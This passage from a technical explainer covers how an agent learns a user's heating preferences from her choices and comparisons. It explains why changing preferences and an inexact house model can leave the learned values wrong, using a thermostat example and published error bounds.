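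An observer watching a person who is a no-regret learner can learn what to do but not how much the person values it. If the observer copies the person's last choice, its total loss stays within one step's loss of the person's, or within one step's loss per state when there are several states. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of estimating the values, there is some no-regret learner for whom the estimates never become accurate. The observer therefore won't know what to do when the action costs change.

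A Boltzmann learner's errors provide the missing information, just as inconsistent answers to comparisons do. A user who takes the bill into account and has a β of 5 per dollar chooses 20 degrees about 51% of the time and 22 about 31% once she has finished learning. The agent can work out from these frequencies and the heating costs that 22 is worth $0.40 more in comfort than 20. Her early choices distort the frequencies, but their influence fades as she makes more choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows β can estimate these learners' values from frequencies. They conjecture, but haven't proved, similar guarantees for decisions based on the estimates.

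Preferences can also change after the user has learned them, for example when she has a baby. Unlike the change of season in Perrault and Boutilier's simulation, such a change makes her old answers wrong. An agent that permanently rules out valuations, as the ellipsoid and centroid methods do, may already have ruled out her new valuation. The agent has to let old answers expire, so it never finishes learning. After each change, the limit on its mistakes would apply afresh only if the agent noticed the change and started learning again.

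### When the known dynamics are wrong

An agent with a wrong model of the house plans badly and may also learn the wrong preferences. Suppose the thermometer is in the hall and the user spends her evenings in a draughty bedroom. When the hall is at 22 degrees, the bedroom reaches only 21, but the agent's model treats the two rooms as equally warm. After an hour of this, she says it was worth $0.71 more than an hour at 18 degrees. The agent records $0.71 as the value of 22 degrees, when the correct figure is $0.90.

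At first the two errors cancel out. At half price, heating to 22 degrees costs $0.40, so the agent expects a net reward of $0.31, which is what the user gets in the draughty room. It therefore correctly prefers 20 degrees, which earns $0.35. Then she has the windows sealed, and the bedroom warms up to match the hall. The agent's model is now accurate, but the agent still values 22 degrees at $0.71, so it stays at 20 and loses her $0.15 an hour.

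*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) traces how this kind of error spreads when the learner never sees the true state. The learner computes a belief about the state from sensor readings and a learned model, uses its beliefs to describe each trajectory, and fits a reward to the user's comparisons of trajectories. An error in the model distorts the beliefs, then the descriptions, and finally the reward.

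New errors enter the beliefs at every step, so they could accumulate without limit. Zolnouri and Cayci show that they don't if the system forgets its past quickly enough. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action. It is 1 if the current state has no effect on the next one and 0 if two states can lead to completely different places. Let κ_Φ be the corresponding overlap for sensor readings. If

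α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

then the expected error in the beliefs never exceeds c/(1 − α), where c is proportional to the error in the model's parameters.

With κ_Φ = 0.6 and κ_P = 0.8, α is 0.44 and the limit is about 1.8 times c. If κ_P falls to 0.6, the limit rises to about 8.3 times c. At 0.5, α is 1.1 and the guarantee no longer applies. A well-insulated house is a difficult case because its temperature in an hour depends heavily on its temperature now, which makes κ_P small. The errors may still be small, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

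Zolnouri and Cayci's limit on the final error in the reward has three parts. The first comes from the randomness of the user's answers and shrinks as she answers more comparisons. The second comes from the wrong model and doesn't shrink with more answers. The third comes from a stabilising term in the fitting procedure, which the method needs when the comparisons don't cover every feature well. The estimates can therefore settle as answers accumulate and still be wrong, as the estimate of the agent in the draughty house would at $0.71.

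Their remedy is to improve the model, and they give a method for estimating it from sensor readings. The guarantee holds only if the estimate starts reasonably close to the truth and the model has the right mathematical form. The designer can also have the agent keep the user's original answers and the sensor readings from the time, rather than just the values it inferred from them. If someone later finds the draught, the agent can reinterpret those answers as ratings of 21 degrees. A thermometer in the bedroom would have prevented the error.
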